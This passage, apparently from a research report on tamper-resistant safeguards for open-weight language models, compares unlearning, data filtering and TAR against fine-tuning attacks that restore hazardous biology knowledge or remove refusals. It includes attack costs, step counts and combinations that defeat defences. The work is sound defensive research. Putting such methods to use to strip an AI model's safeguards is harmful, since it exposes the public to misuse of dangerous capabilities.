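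TAR was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than ten points. However, the TAR model's output was often not fluent, so an attacker would have had little use for it.

### Compared with a model that never unlearned

Rosati and colleagues counted how many training steps an unlearned model needed to pass 60% on the biology questions. They also ran the same training on a Llama-3.1-8B that had not unlearned anything, a useful comparison that the earlier attacks lack. By their scoring, that model started at 48.2%, so it too needed some training to reach 60%. They tried five training speeds and ran each three times.

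| Method | Starting accuracy | Steps at the second-fastest speed | Fewest steps at any speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No unlearning** | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |
| **ELM** | 20.4% | 23 | 20 |
| **Circuit breaking** | 25.1% | 23 | 23 |
| **RMU** | 25.9% | 30 | 23 |
| **RepNoise** | 32.5% | 30 | 30 |
| **NPO** | 28.2% | 40 | 40 |
| **SimNPO, a simpler NPO** | 33.7% | 40 | 30 |
| **NPO-SAM, a sturdier NPO** | 27.5% | 43 | 43 |
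| **TAR** | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| **Gradient difference** | 22.7% | 70 | 50 |

At the second-fastest speed, RMU delayed the attacker by ten steps. For ELM and circuit breaking, the average delay was only three steps. All the figures are consistent with a score checked once every ten steps and averaged over three runs, so ten steps may be the smallest difference a single run could show.

Most of the unlearned models learned almost like a model that still had all of the knowledge. If these methods had erased it, the models should have learned like one that had never seen it. A different model, whose developers had filtered its training data, was still at 47.6% after 510 steps at the same speed. Unlearning had lowered the scores by 15 to 28 points, and a few dozen steps more than made up the loss.

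The delay costs the attacker very little. At roughly one cent per step, in line with Casper and colleagues' estimate, RMU adds ten cents to the cost of the attack and gradient difference adds fifty.

The results also depend heavily on the attacker's settings. At the slowest speed, seven of the nine methods kept the model below 60% for all 510 steps, whereas the original model reached 60% in 93. A developer who tested only that speed could have reported that most of the methods resist relearning. As with attacks on refusal, a failed attack is weak evidence of resistance unless someone has also searched for stronger attacks.

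### Broken models that look resistant

In that comparison, the models unlearned with TAR and gradient difference relearned most slowly. The same two methods left Che and colleagues with models that could barely hold a conversation. A model that badly damaged may relearn slowly because it has trouble learning anything.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for a way to tell this kind of damage from successful removal. They measured how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to its own weights on three kinds of text: hazardous material, harmless material from the same field, and ordinary text from Wikipedia. For each weight θᵢ, the sensitivity is

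*F*ᵢ = the average over the texts of (∂*L*/∂θᵢ)²,

where *L* is the loss. A large value means that a small change to that weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts the text. They then compare the full lists of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

shift = ‖*F*_before − *F*_after‖ / ‖*F*_before‖.

Ideally, unlearning would cause a large shift on hazardous text and very little on the other two.

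The same relearning attack produced three groups of results on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Three methods had hardly changed the model, and the attack raised their models' scores by at most 0.6 points. Five had caused a large shift on hazardous text but little on ordinary text, and their models regained 5.9 to 30.2 points. RMU was in this group, with a gain of 27.4 points. The last three had caused large shifts on both hazardous and ordinary text, and their models regained at most 1.2 points.

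The attack recovered the least from models that the unlearning method had either left unchanged or wrecked, so low recovery alone does not show that a method worked. Gradient ascent wrecked the model, raising its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) about a thousandfold.

The shift itself doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. Across the 11 models, those with a larger shift on hazardous text tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65), but partly because the models that barely changed had nothing to recover. A simpler safeguard is to report three scores together: hazardous knowledge before the attack, hazardous knowledge after it, and general ability. The score before the attack shows whether the unlearning method did anything, and the general ability score shows whether it broke the model.

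Rosati and colleagues count a defence as successful if the attacker's training makes the model unusable, because the published version still works for everyone else. That is reasonable, but the defence works only until an attacker finds a way to train the model without ruining it, and they showed that an informed attacker can.

### Moving further from the original weights

A developer who protects refusal has to obstruct harmful training for as long as the attacker keeps trying, because the answers stay in the model. A developer who removes knowledge has a fixed goal, which is to match a model that never saw the material. Many defences of refusal therefore simulate attacks or disrupt the attacker's training, while the newer unlearning methods mostly try to change which weights unlearning alters and how thoroughly it alters them.

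In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied small image classifiers because they could retrain one without the unwanted pictures and use it as the standard for comparison. In their main test, they removed 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes from a collection of 50,000 images. They chose unusual ones because any good classifier recognises a photograph of a typical aeroplane, even one it wasn't trained on.

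The retrained classifier got about half of the 500 right. Several unlearning methods brought the original classifier down to about the same level, so they seemed to have worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the remaining photographs. The retrained classifier stayed at about 50%, but the unlearned ones rose to nearly 100% without being trained on any of the 500 again.

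The methods that failed worst had moved the weights least. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that move them further. One adds random noise to every weight and then retrains the classifier on the pictures it should keep. Another rewards distance directly, with a loss of the form

*L* = *L*_retain(θ) − λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖,

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the new ones, and λ sets how much distance counts. Both methods resisted relearning much better than earlier ones. But the classifiers that resisted best were also the least accurate on new pictures.

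Chen and colleagues argue that distance is the wrong thing to measure, because it counts movement in any direction. They added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until its distance from the original was 404, close to the 443 of a model they had unlearned by pruning, or setting chosen weights to zero. The noisy model still scored 56.2% on cybersecurity questions, compared with 58.3% for a reference model, so it had forgotten almost nothing. After further training on harmless text, its score fell by 2.7 points, while the pruned model's fell by 1.2. Someone who looked only at distance, or only at the change in score after this training, would have rated the noise as a good defence.

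They propose a score that depends on which weights have changed:

score = cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*).

*D* lists the squared change in each weight. *F* is high for weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the text to keep, and *R* is high for weights where the reverse is true. The score is therefore high when unlearning has mainly changed the weights with high *F* and left those with high *R* alone. Random noise changes both kinds equally, so the two terms nearly cancel.

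This score predicted resistance much better than distance did. Without the pruned models, the rank correlation with recovered knowledge was −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance, where −1 would be perfect, so the advantage doesn't come only from rating the paper's own pruning method highly. For the larger of the two Llama models, the correlation for distance was slightly positive, which is the wrong direction. These figures come from only 24 models and concern facts about invented authors, which may be easier to unlearn than pretrained knowledge.

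The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Siddiqui and colleagues added noise and then retrained on nearly all of the original data, which repaired what the classifier should know and left the rest damaged. Chen and colleagues added noise without any repair. Distance may be useful when a developer can carry out the repair, but it doesn't show what the model has lost. For large language models, retraining on most of the original data would defeat the purpose of unlearning.

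The pruning method is also only a partial solution. On the invented authors, one version's score rose from 0.093 to 0.195 when the attacker had both kinds of text. That is far better than RMU, but a model that never saw the text hardly improved. On the cybersecurity questions, the pruned Qwen model still scored 42.9% before any attack, well above chance. The attack in that test used only harmless text.

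### Minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also argue that robustness depends on where unlearning changes the model, but they look at activations instead of weights. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along the many others, the minor components. The dominant components carry patterns common to many texts. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change.

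Their theory gives the share of the change that an attack reverses along one component as roughly

recovered share = 1 − exp(−*c* × σ² × *T*),

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that component, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. As an invented example, let *c* be 0.03 and *T* be 100. A component with a variance of 1 recovers 95% of its change, while one with a variance of 0.01 recovers 3%. Training on almost any text from the field pushes the dominant components back, but has little effect on the minor ones.

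Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training can reduce the loss mainly by changing the minor components. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a method related to circuit breaking that pushes the output of certain layers away from the original output. They also tried adding an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from each training update.

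They used Deeb and Roger's test, so the scores after the attack are for facts the attacker did not have. These are the results for hazardous biology, on which the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.0%:

| Method | After unlearning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **RMU** | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| **RMU + MCU** | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| **MLP Breaking** | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| **MLP Breaking + MCU** | 29.1% | 57.5% |
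| **MLP Breaking + CIR** | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| **MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU** | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MCU made little difference here on its own. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding MCU removed about half of what was left. The full combination ended close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. The combination did slightly worse on cybersecurity (31.6%) and historical dates (30.9%), but still far better than the methods that Deeb and Roger tested.

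This is the best evidence so far that unlearning a finished language model can get close to erasure. But the theory behind it describes only a delay in recovery. According to the formula, a component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover, and each step takes little compute. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the attacker's updates along minor components largely cancel out, so even unlimited training would not restore them reliably. That argument relies on a simplified, linear picture of training. The held-out test can also miss facts that are hidden separately, and changes spread over many minor components might hide facts this way. Other researchers have yet to show how well the method withstands attacks designed to break it, and many of the refusal defences failed against such attacks.

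### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Most unlearning methods try to remove unwanted knowledge from weights that already contain it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is difficult, even when the developer knows exactly how the finished model should behave.

Researchers trained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained a second model on English alone, as a reference for a model with no knowledge of Korean. Then they trained the first model to imitate the second until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages, so the first model behaved as if it had forgotten Korean.

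When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the imitator learned Korean much faster than the model that had never seen it, because its knowledge of Korean had survived the imitation training. They then repeated the imitation with a new network that started from random weights, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Both imitators had learned from the same outputs, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. Rupa and Andy had found that a probe could still detect traces of a secret after similar imitation training. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, an attacker could use the remaining knowledge to relearn Korean faster.

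A developer who wants to unlearn something usually doesn't have a model that never saw it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the perfect teacher with an ordinary unlearned model and proceeded in three steps:

1. Unlearn the unwanted capability with an existing method, even if it only suppresses it.
2. Create a new network of the same design with random weights.
3. Train the new network to match the unlearned model's outputs on ordinary text.

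This kind of copying is called distillation. The new network learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that the unlearned model retains but never uses. The copies relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than the unlearned models they came from, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

A model trained to copy an unlearned teacher can only be as good as that teacher. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the copy trained from that teacher was less resistant to relearning.

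The obvious drawback is the cost of training a new network from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights without replacing them entirely:

θ_new = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × *N*.

*N* is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then repairs the damaged copy. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair. This resembles the noise-and-retrain method that Siddiqui and colleagues used on image classifiers, except that the repair distills from the unlearned model, so nobody has to sort the training text first.

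At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But these results come from small models, and Korean is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

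For a leading system that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, 60% of the compute is still very expensive. However, developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. A developer who plans to publish only the smaller model could unlearn the hazardous material from the large one first, without adding to the cost of distillation.

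## Experiments that filter the training data

Distilling an unlearned model into a new network slowed relearning because the new weights had never held the removed knowledge. Data filtering produces such weights more directly, by keeping the hazardous text out of pretraining. Filtered models have resisted relearning much longer than most unlearned ones, though how much longer depends heavily on what the attacker trains them on. Filtering has far less effect on whether a model refuses harmful requests.

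### A filter in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied how much text about hazardous biology the training data contained. The main collection had about 410 million documents, far too many for experts to read, so they built a filter with two stages:

1. A keyword list checks every document. A large language model drew up the list, which has 6,178 technical terms, from the biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms, and they stay in the training data without further review.
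2. A classifier reads the rest. This is a small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that judges whether a text is really about the hazardous subjects. The filter discards whatever scores above a chosen threshold.

Running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier is meant to identify those harmless documents so they can be kept. The "strong" filter doesn't use the classifier and removes everything the list flags, which is 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The "weak" filter does the same in the main stage and uses the classifier only in a shorter final stage, which contains more science.

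These are the scores before any attack:

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WMDP biology, all questions** | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| **Questions that other models could answer from the options alone** | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| **The remaining 868 questions** | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| **Each answer scored separately** | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| **MMLU, general knowledge** | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

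When the models can't compare the answer options, the filtered ones score about the same as guessing, so some of their higher scores elsewhere must come from cues in the options. A lack of exam practice doesn't explain the low scores, because further training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions, screened for hazardous biology, raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by only about two points each.

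The unfiltered model had limited knowledge too. O'Brien and colleagues trained it until it passed 50% on the full exam, then spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4% on the same exam. A model that strong would have more hazardous knowledge to lose, and might also learn more from whatever the filter missed.

### Ten thousand steps

The attack used the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology collection, including the papers the exam questions were based on, so the attacker had much of the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the whole collection twice, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They listed ten earlier papers with fine-tuning attacks meant to recover hazardous biology knowledge. The longest attack ran for 3,000 steps, and the attacks in four of the papers ran for 20 or fewer.

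The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, whether or not the unfiltered model was also trained against disturbed activations. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards added after pretraining.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

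One attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models. It altered their activations without changing their weights, and it raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not when each answer was presented separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice exams.

The researchers hoped to make the models even harder to retrain by teaching them false biology. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This slightly slowed relearning on one test, but on the others it more often raised the filtered model's scores. They suspect that text full of biological terms made the models better at spotting cues in the exam. The false documents may also have been inconsistent with one another, because the language model rewrote each one separately.

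### A filtered model that passed 60% in 126 steps

The filtered model that stayed below 50% for 510 steps in Rosati and colleagues' comparison was the one with the strong filter. At their fastest training speed, however, it passed 60% after about 126 steps. That is hard to square with resistance to 10,000 steps until one looks at what each attacker used:

| | Attack with papers | Attack with exam questions |
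|---|---|---|
| **Who ran it** | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
| **Training material** | 24,453 scientific papers | 1,020 WMDP biology questions with their answers |
| **Longest run** | 10,000 steps, two passes through the papers | 510 steps, three passes through the questions |
| **Test** | 868 questions without the most obvious shortcuts, and a test that scores each answer separately | 255 other questions from the full exam |
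| **Measure of success** | Accuracy during the attack, compared with other defences | First score above 60% |

The attacker in the right-hand column trained the model on one part of an exam and tested it on another. By step 126, the model had seen about 750 questions. This training teaches facts, but it also teaches how the exam's writers tend to word correct answers. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% on these questions when shown only the answer options.

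These shortcuts can't account for the whole rise. The questions that all three of those models could answer from the options make up 32% of the exam. If the filtered model had learned to answer all of these and improved on nothing else, it would have scored about 55%. It scored 61.8%, so its score on the other questions must have risen from about 35% to at least 44%, assuming the 255 test questions had a typical mix. Those other questions may have weaker shortcuts, and some overlap with each other in content. Luck may also have raised the score slightly, because the standard error on 255 questions is about three points and each run ended the first time its score passed 60%.

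The 60% threshold is also strange for this model. Its unfiltered counterpart scored only 52.8% before any attack, so passing 60% required more than restoring what the filter had removed. Running the same attack on the unfiltered counterpart would help show how much the filter contributed. If that model also needed about 100 steps, the 126 steps would be little evidence that the filter helped. If it needed ten, the filter would have caused a real but short delay.

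The two results are compatible, then, but the shorter attack should lower confidence in the 10,000-step figure. O'Brien and colleagues used one training speed in their main attack, and Rosati and colleagues got very different results at two different speeds. A few hundred well-made questions and answers may also teach a model to pass an exam faster than hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific prose. Even so, at the fastest speed the filtered model took nearly twice as many steps as the most resistant unlearned model.

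### When the filter makes mistakes

Any filter will miss some hazardous text and discard some that is useful. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, wanted a method that would tolerate such mistakes. Theirs is called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It lets the model learn the unwanted subject, but in a small part of the network that the developer can delete:

1. Before training, set aside a few units in every layer for the unwanted subject.
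2. When the training text has a label saying that it belongs to that subject, update only those units.
3. On some of the other text, switch those units off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. Train the whole network normally on everything else, including any text whose label is uncertain.
5. After training, set the reserved units to zero.

The method differs most from a filter in its fourth step. Once the reserved units have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly updates those units too. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million tokens of the Spanish unlabelled. After the reserved units were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than a million tokens. With a filter, the model would have learned Spanish from all 144 million unlabelled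 tokens.

They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter left out only articles classified as biology. A strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter, and it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. SGTM also slowed learning, by the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute.

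However, SGTM was not clearly harder to reverse than filtering. The SGTM model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to bring its loss on biology down to that of a model trained on everything. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps, the weakly filtered one 325, and a model that had unlearned biology through RMU 50. The paper's abstract reports SGTM's sevenfold advantage over RMU, but strict filtering had the same advantage.

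Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also reduced the damage from filtering, by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. A harmless document can contain a few sentences on a forbidden subject, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or remove the harmless text with them. If the sentences stay, models can learn from them. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

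A classifier labels each token as medical or not, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. In one version of the method, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces each medical token. Filtering by token and filtering by document both reduced the model's knowledge of biology too, but for the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering by token reduced it less.

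Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = *C* / *C*′,

where *C* is the compute used to train the filtered model and *C*′ is the compute with which an unfiltered model would have become equally good at predicting medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. In other words, the token-filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. It scored around chance on two medical exams and did no worse on the subjects it was meant to keep.

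The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because one might expect larger models to learn more from the data the filter misses. But it was measured on models that nobody had attacked. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

### Training against a subject during pretraining

Filtering tells a model nothing about how to behave when it meets the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the discarded documents to push the model away from it. They, too, chose medicine as the subject. First they remove the most medical documents, up to 20% of all the tokens. The model then trains normally on what is left, except that after every 50 steps it takes one step on the most medical of the removed documents, in the opposite direction. In its simplest form, the two kinds of step are

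ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × ∇*L*(kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + *c* × η × ∇*L*(medical text).

As before, θ is the weights, η is the step size, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. The ordinary step makes the kept text easier to predict, and the suppression step makes the medical text harder to predict. The multiplier *c* was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

The suppression step is plain gradient ascent, which badly damaged finished models in the unlearning experiments. It did much less damage during pretraining, probably because the ordinary training steps in between repeatedly restore the knowledge the model is meant to retain. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other, more elaborate ways of suppressing the medical text, such as training the model to imitate a weaker one, but none gave a better trade-off.

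Suppression was much more effective during pretraining than afterward. A 521-million-parameter model suppressed during pretraining took 13.5 times as much fine-tuning to relearn medicine as one trained only on filtered data. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data, finished training and then applied gradient ascent to the same documents, relearning took only 1.06 times as much. The method also depends on keeping separate running averages of past updates for the two kinds of step. With shared averages, medicine seemed even more suppressed at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of an attack, and the model's knowledge of biology collapsed.

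The table gives the amount of fine-tuning that brought each model's loss on the removed subject down to that of a model trained on everything:

| Method | Parameters | Subject | With this method | With document filtering | With RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SGTM** | 254 million | Biology | 350 steps (92 million tokens) | 325 to 350 steps (85 to 92 million tokens) | 50 steps (13 million tokens) |
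| **Token-level filtering, original test** | Up to 1.8 billion | Medicine | About 10 times the amount for unlearning | – | – |
| **Token-level filtering, in the DETER tests** | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.23 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens, with filtering |
| **DETER** | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens, with filtering |

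RMU looks better than filtering in the last two rows and much worse in the first because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model already trained on filtered data. Their figure of 0.15 million tokens is for both safeguards together, so adding RMU to filtering increased the attacker's work by about 50%, whereas adding suppression during pretraining multiplied it by 20.

The token counts in different rows also can't be compared directly, because the experiments used different models, subjects and measures. Document filtering is listed at 92 million tokens in one experiment and 0.10 million in another, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted the attack for about 300 million. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the attacker's fastest settings. Before the attack, their filtered model's loss on medical papers was only 0.21 above that of the unfiltered model, a gap so small that it may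 close before the model has learned much medicine.

The DETER model started 8.04 above the target, so part of the attacker's extra work went into undoing the suppression. That can't explain all of the extra work, because the model with filtering and RMU started 4.05 above the target and still reached it almost as fast as the model with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi leave open what suppression during pretraining does inside the network. On medical exam questions, the DETER model did worse than the filtered model throughout a longer attack, but by the end it did no worse than the token-filtered model.

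None of this would delay an attacker for long. Papers in the WMDP collection average roughly 6,000 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 340. The larger amount is 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. However, the multiple over filtering rose steadily with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters to 20 at 1.03 billion. If the trend continued to models a hundred times larger, suppression could become a serious obstacle, but Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and tested only medicine.

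### Why filtering does less for dispositions

Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data is meant to keep a model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two research teams that in 2025 left out toxic and harmful text instead, to make models better behaved. After safety training, both teams' filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. Maini and colleagues, one of the teams, suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

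O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models. One was trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and both were then trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on harmful examples worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. The filtered model was much more vulnerable than the unfiltered one to prompts that opened with several examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well, so their vulnerability wasn't simply a result of their small size.

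O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by separating knowledge from propensities, which are roughly what this report calls dispositions. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. If a developer removes the few thousand documents that describe a laboratory technique, the remaining text will not specify it. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to attempt whatever the user asks, requires no precise information, so the model can learn it from ordinary text.

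This fits the counting argument. A model can comply with a harmful request using only the rule it already follows for harmless ones, which is to do what the user asks. Every helpful answer in the training data teaches that rule, so no developer could filter out all those answers and still have a useful assistant. Safety training later adds refusal as an exception. Filtering can remove every harmful example a model might imitate, but an attacker can supply new ones in a prompt or a small dataset.

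There is little direct evidence, however. The experiment on propensities used two small models, while the experiments on knowledge used larger ones from a different developer, with a different filter and no assistant training. Any of these differences could affect the result. The judge graded the answers for correctness as well as compliance, so the scores partly reflect what the models knew. A better test would remove hazardous facts from one copy of a dataset and harmful behaviour from another, train the same kind of model on each, and attack both models the same way.

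A result from Rathi and Radford also supports the distinction. Models trained on data with medical content removed by token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. A model can apparently recognise a subject well enough to decline questions on it without knowing much about it. Developers can therefore filter for knowledge and still add refusal training afterwards, while filtering for toxicity may make that training less effective.

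### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use information provided in its prompt. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the WMDP collection. The closed-book version of the test includes only the question, while the open-book version adds the abstract, which contains the answer.

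The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which had failed against fine-tuning, often stopped them from answering correctly even then, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. The combination also resisted attacks that put example questions in the prompt, and attacks on the model's activations, better than filtering alone.

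No defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with an open-book prompt, which supplies the filtered knowledge as text. This is probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking while the text makes up for the filtering, and an attacker with the weights can do both. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be similarly vulnerable to text supplied in the prompt, since it too only removes knowledge from the weights.

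It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper and give it to the model could also read it. The open-book questions were designed to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract, so they mostly test reading. Planning a long technical project from many papers would also require background knowledge that no single paper spells out, and a filtered model may lack that too. But a model that can explain a difficult paper to a beginner provides help that the paper alone doesn't. The test can't show which consideration matters more.

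A company that keeps its weights private could use the same weakness to its advantage by training one filtered model for everyone and giving vetted researchers access to a separate library of the removed material.

### What good training data costs

Relearning also works eventually on a filtered model if the attacker has suitable training material. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour per processor.

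The larger expense is the data. WMDP cost at least $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate from this that good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert time, and perhaps more for truly dangerous material, which fewer people can write or check. An attacker who wants to reverse a refusal avoids this expense, because ten examples of compliance can be enough.

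The cost could be lower. Li and colleagues' figure covers thousands of expert-written questions in three fields, whereas the papers used in the attack were already in the public medical literature. The attack by Rosati and colleagues suggests that a small amount of well-chosen material can achieve a lot, at least on an exam. Only one team has to pay the cost if it then shares the retrained model. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter removed, which was sensible because the collection would save an attacker much of the work of assembling one. They say that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

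## Experiments that test both goals

A filtered model in one paper is hard to compare with a refusal-trained model in another, because the papers usually differ in model size, training, attacker and measure of success. A few studies get closer to a fair comparison by applying one defence to both goals, or by attacking both safeguards in nearly the same model. OpenAI has also measured what an attacker gains from removing its open-weight model's refusals, and how much additional training adds to that gain.

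### One defence, two losses

Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, to protect either refusal or the removal of knowledge. It works in five steps:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard. For refusal, Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had one. For hazardous knowledge, train the model so that each token of hazardous text produces a random activation, much as in RMU.
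2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how unsafe the copy is at several points during this attack.
4. Measure how well the original still predicts ordinary text, and how far its activations on that text have drifted.
5. Adjust the original to improve both measurements, then return to step 2 with a new attack.

The loss is

*L* = λ × *L*_attacked(θ + δ) + *L*_retain(θ),

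where θ is the original's weights, δ is the change made by the simulated attack, and λ sets how much surviving the attack counts. Strictly speaking, δ depends on θ, because an attack on a slightly different model would take a slightly different path. Following that dependence through 64 steps is impractical, so TAR treats δ as fixed and applies to θ the gradient it measured at θ + δ. PATCHER, the refusal defence described earlier, has nearly the same loss.

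The two goals need different versions of *L*_attacked. For knowledge, TAR maximises the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions on hazardous text:

*L*_attacked = −*H*, where *H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*)

and the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. Entropy is highest when the model considers every token equally likely. With only four possible tokens, it is 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. A model with maximum entropy on a subject has nothing to say about it.

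Tamirisa and colleagues first tried maximising the attacker's loss. The model learned to make the loss rise sharply for the first few steps of the attack, but it then fell quickly. Maximising entropy instead kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack. In one test the loss stayed high for 1,000 steps, although the simulated attacks used in training had lasted only 64.

For refusal, TAR uses a preference loss from a method called direct preference optimisation. Each training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal *r* and a harmful answer *h*. The simulated attacker trains the copy on *h*, and the loss is

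*L*_attacked = −log σ(β × [log(*P*(*r*)/*P*₀(*r*)) − log(*P*(*h*)/*P*₀(*h*))]).

*P* is the probability the attacked copy gives to a response, *P*₀ is the probability a fixed reference model gives to it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small if the attacked copy still favours the refusal more strongly than the reference model does.

This requirement is much weaker than maximum entropy, because the model only has to keep preferring one response to another and can still write both. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily keep the attacker's loss high.

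### TAR's results on each goal

They attacked the biology model in 26 ways, the chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24 and the refusal model in five, and averaged the results for each. The figures for knowledge are accuracy on WMDP, and those for refusal are the success rate of jailbreaks after tampering:

| Goal | Undefended | TAR, after attack | General ability without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
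| **Remove biology** | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| **Remove chemistry** | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| **Remove cybersecurity** | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |
| **Protect refusal** | 72.5% | 63.9% | 8.1 → 6.3 out of 10 |

(General ability is accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects in the first three rows and a conversation score in the last.)

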